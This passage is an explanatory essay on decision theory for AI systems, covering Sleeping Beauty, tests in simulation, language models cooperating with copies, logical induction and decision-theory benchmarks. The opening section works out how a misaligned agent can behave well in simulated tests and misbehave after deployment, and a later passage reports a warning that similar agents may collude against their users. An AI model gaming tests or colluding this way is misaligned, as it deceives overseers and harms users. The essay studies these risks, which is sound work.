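Some AI systems may face Beauty's situation literally. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an agent that people test in simulation before deploying it. Such a test is informative only if the agent can't tell the simulation from the real world and forgets whether it has been tested before. The software in the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, by contrast, recognised emissions tests.

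In one of their examples, a misaligned agent gets 10 for misbehaving once deployed and 1 for behaving well. The tester first runs a simulation with probability 4/5. If the agent behaves well in it, the tester runs a second with probability 4/5. An agent that misbehaves in a simulation gets 0. If it behaves well with probability g each time it acts, its policy is worth

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g),

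where the first bracket is its chance of reaching deployment. The best g is about 0.55, which averages 2.43. Always misbehaving averages 2, and always behaving well averages 1.

An agent that reasons like a thirder and follows CDT could miss this policy. If it expects always to misbehave, it would lose 0.2 on average by behaving well just once, so misbehaving is stable. Choosing the policy in advance helps the agent but not the tester, because the agent passes more tests and so misbehaves after deployment about 22% of the time, compared with 20% if it always misbehaves.

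More testing solves this problem. If the tester always runs n simulations, the best g is 10n/(9(n + 1)), capped at 1. That is about 0.74 for two simulations and 1 for nine or more. With at least nine simulations, an agent that chose its policy this way would always behave well, as long as it still couldn't recognise a test.

Privacy is another reason to build an AI that forgets. A medical system that looks for blood donors might have to delete everything it learns about unsuitable candidates, or people wouldn't trust it with their medical histories. An inventor who needs funding has to reveal an idea that an investor could steal, and might prefer to show it to an AI that will forget it. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that a team whose members share a goal but can't communicate is mathematically equivalent to one player with imperfect recall.

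In all these problems, the designer states the payoffs, so nobody has to ask whether the system is selfish.

### Copies and near-copies

AI agents increasingly deal with other agents built on the same model or a similar one. It is unclear how alike two systems must be before one should treat the other's decision as linked to its own. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule based on b, the probability that the other player would make the same change as you. If neither of the two women with buttons is pressing, starting to press is worth 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1 pounds, so it pays if b is above 1/3. With b at 0, the rule gives the usual game-theoretic answer, and with b at 1, it treats the players as exact copies. Anyone who follows CDT will reject the rule, because b measures only a correlation.

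The researchers then gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. The rule favours cooperation above 50%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never at 100%. The older GPT-4o chose almost at random. The samples were small, with ten answers for each setting.

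The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and seldom mentioned everyone's welfare. As the similarity rose, they more often treated the other player's choice as predictable from their own. The procedure requires roughly this reasoning for linked decisions.

The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score was informative. Kundu and colleagues told them that some scores came from random dice rolls or coin tosses. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

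The results also depended on who measured the similarity. When the researchers compared the models' answers to very hard exam questions, they found little agreement, and models that received these scores nearly always defected. When the models judged one another from the same kind of answers and the reasoning behind them, they gave higher scores and cooperated more. Their average payoff rose from 1.02 to 1.62, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. The higher payoff doesn't show that the judgements were accurate, because two players who wrongly believe that their choices are linked will also do well if both cooperate, although a player will lose if the other doesn't share that belief.

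### Using bets to form beliefs

The procedure also needs prior probabilities, which are hard to provide for mathematical claims. The ordinary rules of probability require you to be certain of any statement that follows from the axioms, even if nobody has proved it yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to such statements and improves them over time. The algorithm turns an argument about bets into a working procedure, at least in theory.

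The algorithm treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. The share's price on a given day is the algorithm's probability for the statement, and traders can buy or sell at that price while a slow theorem prover supplies proofs. The algorithm has to set prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits.

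Suppose it kept pricing the claim "the nth digit of π is 7" at 20 cents as n increased. A trader could sell one share for each digit. If the digits behave as though they were random, she would pay out $1 on about a tenth of the shares, so she would gain an average of about 10 cents per digit forever. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, long before anyone calculates the digits.

The same condition makes related prices consistent. If the claims that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1 each cost 60 cents, a trader can sell both for $1.20 and will never owe more than $1. The algorithm may make this mistake occasionally, because a few gains of 20 cents add up to a limited profit. But if it kept making the mistake in a pattern that a trader could efficiently detect, the trader's profits would have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their condition as a weaker version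 of de Finetti's rule against Dutch books, for reasoners who can't work everything out at once.

Armstrong asks which bets Sleeping Beauty should take so that he doesn't need her credence. A logical inductor uses bets to form its credences, which are the prices of shares. This works because every share pays out once, whereas the number of tickets Beauty buys depends on the coin toss.

The algorithm is also far from a practical source of priors. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it uses its resources inefficiently, that it doesn't make decisions, and that its guarantees hold only in the long run. An updateless agent would also have to choose which day's prices to use. Early prices are unreliable, but by a later day the theorem prover may have proved or disproved the statement the agent is betting on. Dai's list of open problems includes how an agent can be updateless about logical facts.

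### What language models can do

In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what its copies or a predictor will do. They found that more capable models were more likely to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, as EDT recommends. The current version of the question set is called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which random guessing scores 40%. Another 130 questions ask about a model's attitudes, such as which box it would take.

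Models now answer nearly all of the factual questions correctly; *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. The index also covers less settled matters. Models rate 1,461 arguments against short texts on decision theory, philosophy and AI risk, and the researchers compare these ratings with those of experts. They also test models for consistency, for example by checking that a model doesn't consider "A and B" more likely than A. The best model overall, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 in August 2026, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Models can therefore apply a decision theory to a stated problem very well, but are less reliable when judging arguments about which theory to use.

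Anthropic found the same trend towards EDT when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, as Kundu and colleagues note. But DTBench rarely distinguishes EDT followers who update from those who don't. Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT and found only two where updating made a difference. Results on the benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle the bet on a calculator's answer.

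No systematic test of language models on Sleeping Beauty appears to exist. The closest is an informal test from early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, in which a blogger asked seven models for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty. All seven took one box and gave 1/3. The blogger used only a few prompts and found that the models' stated confidence changed with the wording. The blogger could sometimes persuade Claude to adopt the double-halfer position, with 55% confidence.

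The prompt mentioned no bets, so nobody knows what these models would pay for Beauty's coupon. Their answers raise a concern because thirders who follow EDT lose to Briggs's Dutch book. Taking one box doesn't prove that a model follows EDT, since one-boxing also follows from UDT. When researchers asked them directly, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both chose functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, in all 100 trials. Offering the models Briggs's bets would show whether they bet in line with that choice.

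Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported in 2025 that the leading models all took one box. In a broader comparison, described in Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the philosopher David Freeborn asked models the questions from a survey of professional philosophers. The models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. Freeborn thinks their training data and instructions may explain some of their views. If so, seven models that answer 1/3 may all be drawing on the same text.

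### A habit worth learning

Perhaps the most useful lesson for an AI from these puzzles is to ask what depends on an answer before giving it, and to have someone specify the payoffs. An engineer who asks how likely it is that the day is busy probably wants to know whether the copies should run their checks. An AI that answers "90%" takes a side in the dispute between SIA and SSA without helping the engineer decide. If it first asks what the checks protect, it can recommend checking every time or a fifth of the time, depending on the reply.

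The blogger's second test shows what can go wrong without this habit. It reduced the prize in Newcomb's closed box from $1 million to $1,001 and left $1,000 in the other box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,001, or about $991, and taking both is worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001, or about $1,010. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Grok calculated similar figures but still took one. CDT, EDT and UDT all recommend taking both at that accuracy, so Grok's choice doesn't follow from any of them. Taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time, and a model that calculated this threshold could have avoided the problem.

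An AI can guard against double counting by writing down how often each copy acts and what the copies earn together. It doesn't need a complete theory of self-locating belief to do this, and a person can check the result.

### Settling a value question by accident

The danger is that an AI will treat the whole procedure as technical when one of its steps is a choice about what matters. For example, UDT's utility function can't express indexical preferences, so a programmer who implemented the theory as written would exclude a user's wish that the money go to *her*. The programmer would make that choice by picking a data format, without anyone arguing for it or perhaps even noticing it.

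Adding up gains has the same problem. Doing so across Beauty's wakings or Clara's copies means taking a side in a dispute about values, even though it looks like an ordinary default and is the right one for the company's customers. An AI that reported only its final recommendation would hide this assumption.

After years of work on UDT, Dai mostly gave up decision theory for metaphilosophy, which studies what philosophical problems are and how people can solve them. His list of unsolved problems gives some idea of why an AI shouldn't treat UDT as finished. In one, most of a population follows UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. Suppose 90% follow UDT and pairs meet at random to play the game with the buttons. UDT followers do best as a group by pressing, which earns each of them (0.9)(2) − (0.1)(1) = £1.70 on average. CDT followers never press, and earn (0.9)(3) = £2.70.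 It isn't obvious whether this counts against UDT or only shows that its followers are unlucky in who else is in the population.

Something similar can happen in training. Researchers had Kimi K2.6 play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Mutual cooperation earned each copy 1 point, mutual defection earned nothing, and a lone defector earned 2 while the other copy lost 1. The researchers compared each attempt with others from the same group. If 12 of 16 attempts cooperate, a cooperator averages about 0.47 against the rest and a defector averages 1.6, so training reinforces defection, even though every copy earns nothing once all defect. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way.

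The researchers designed this training to produce a large effect with few resources, so ordinary training may have a much weaker effect. But their result shows that a model can acquire a general view about decision theory from a scoring rule that nobody chose for philosophical reasons. That view would affect how the model linked its decisions and which policies it recommended. Linking decisions isn't always desirable. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may cooperate with one another against their users.

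An AI could reduce the risk by working out the best policy under several ways of valuing the outcomes and asking a person only when those policies differ. Beauty should buy her coupon at 45p and refuse it at 70p, whether she adds or averages gains. The AI needs to know which she prefers only if the price is between 50p and about 67p. This works less well when the ways of valuing outcomes lead to very different prices. In Armstrong's version of the Presumptuous Philosopher, the acceptable odds range from even to a trillion trillion to one, so the AI would have to ask about almost every bet.
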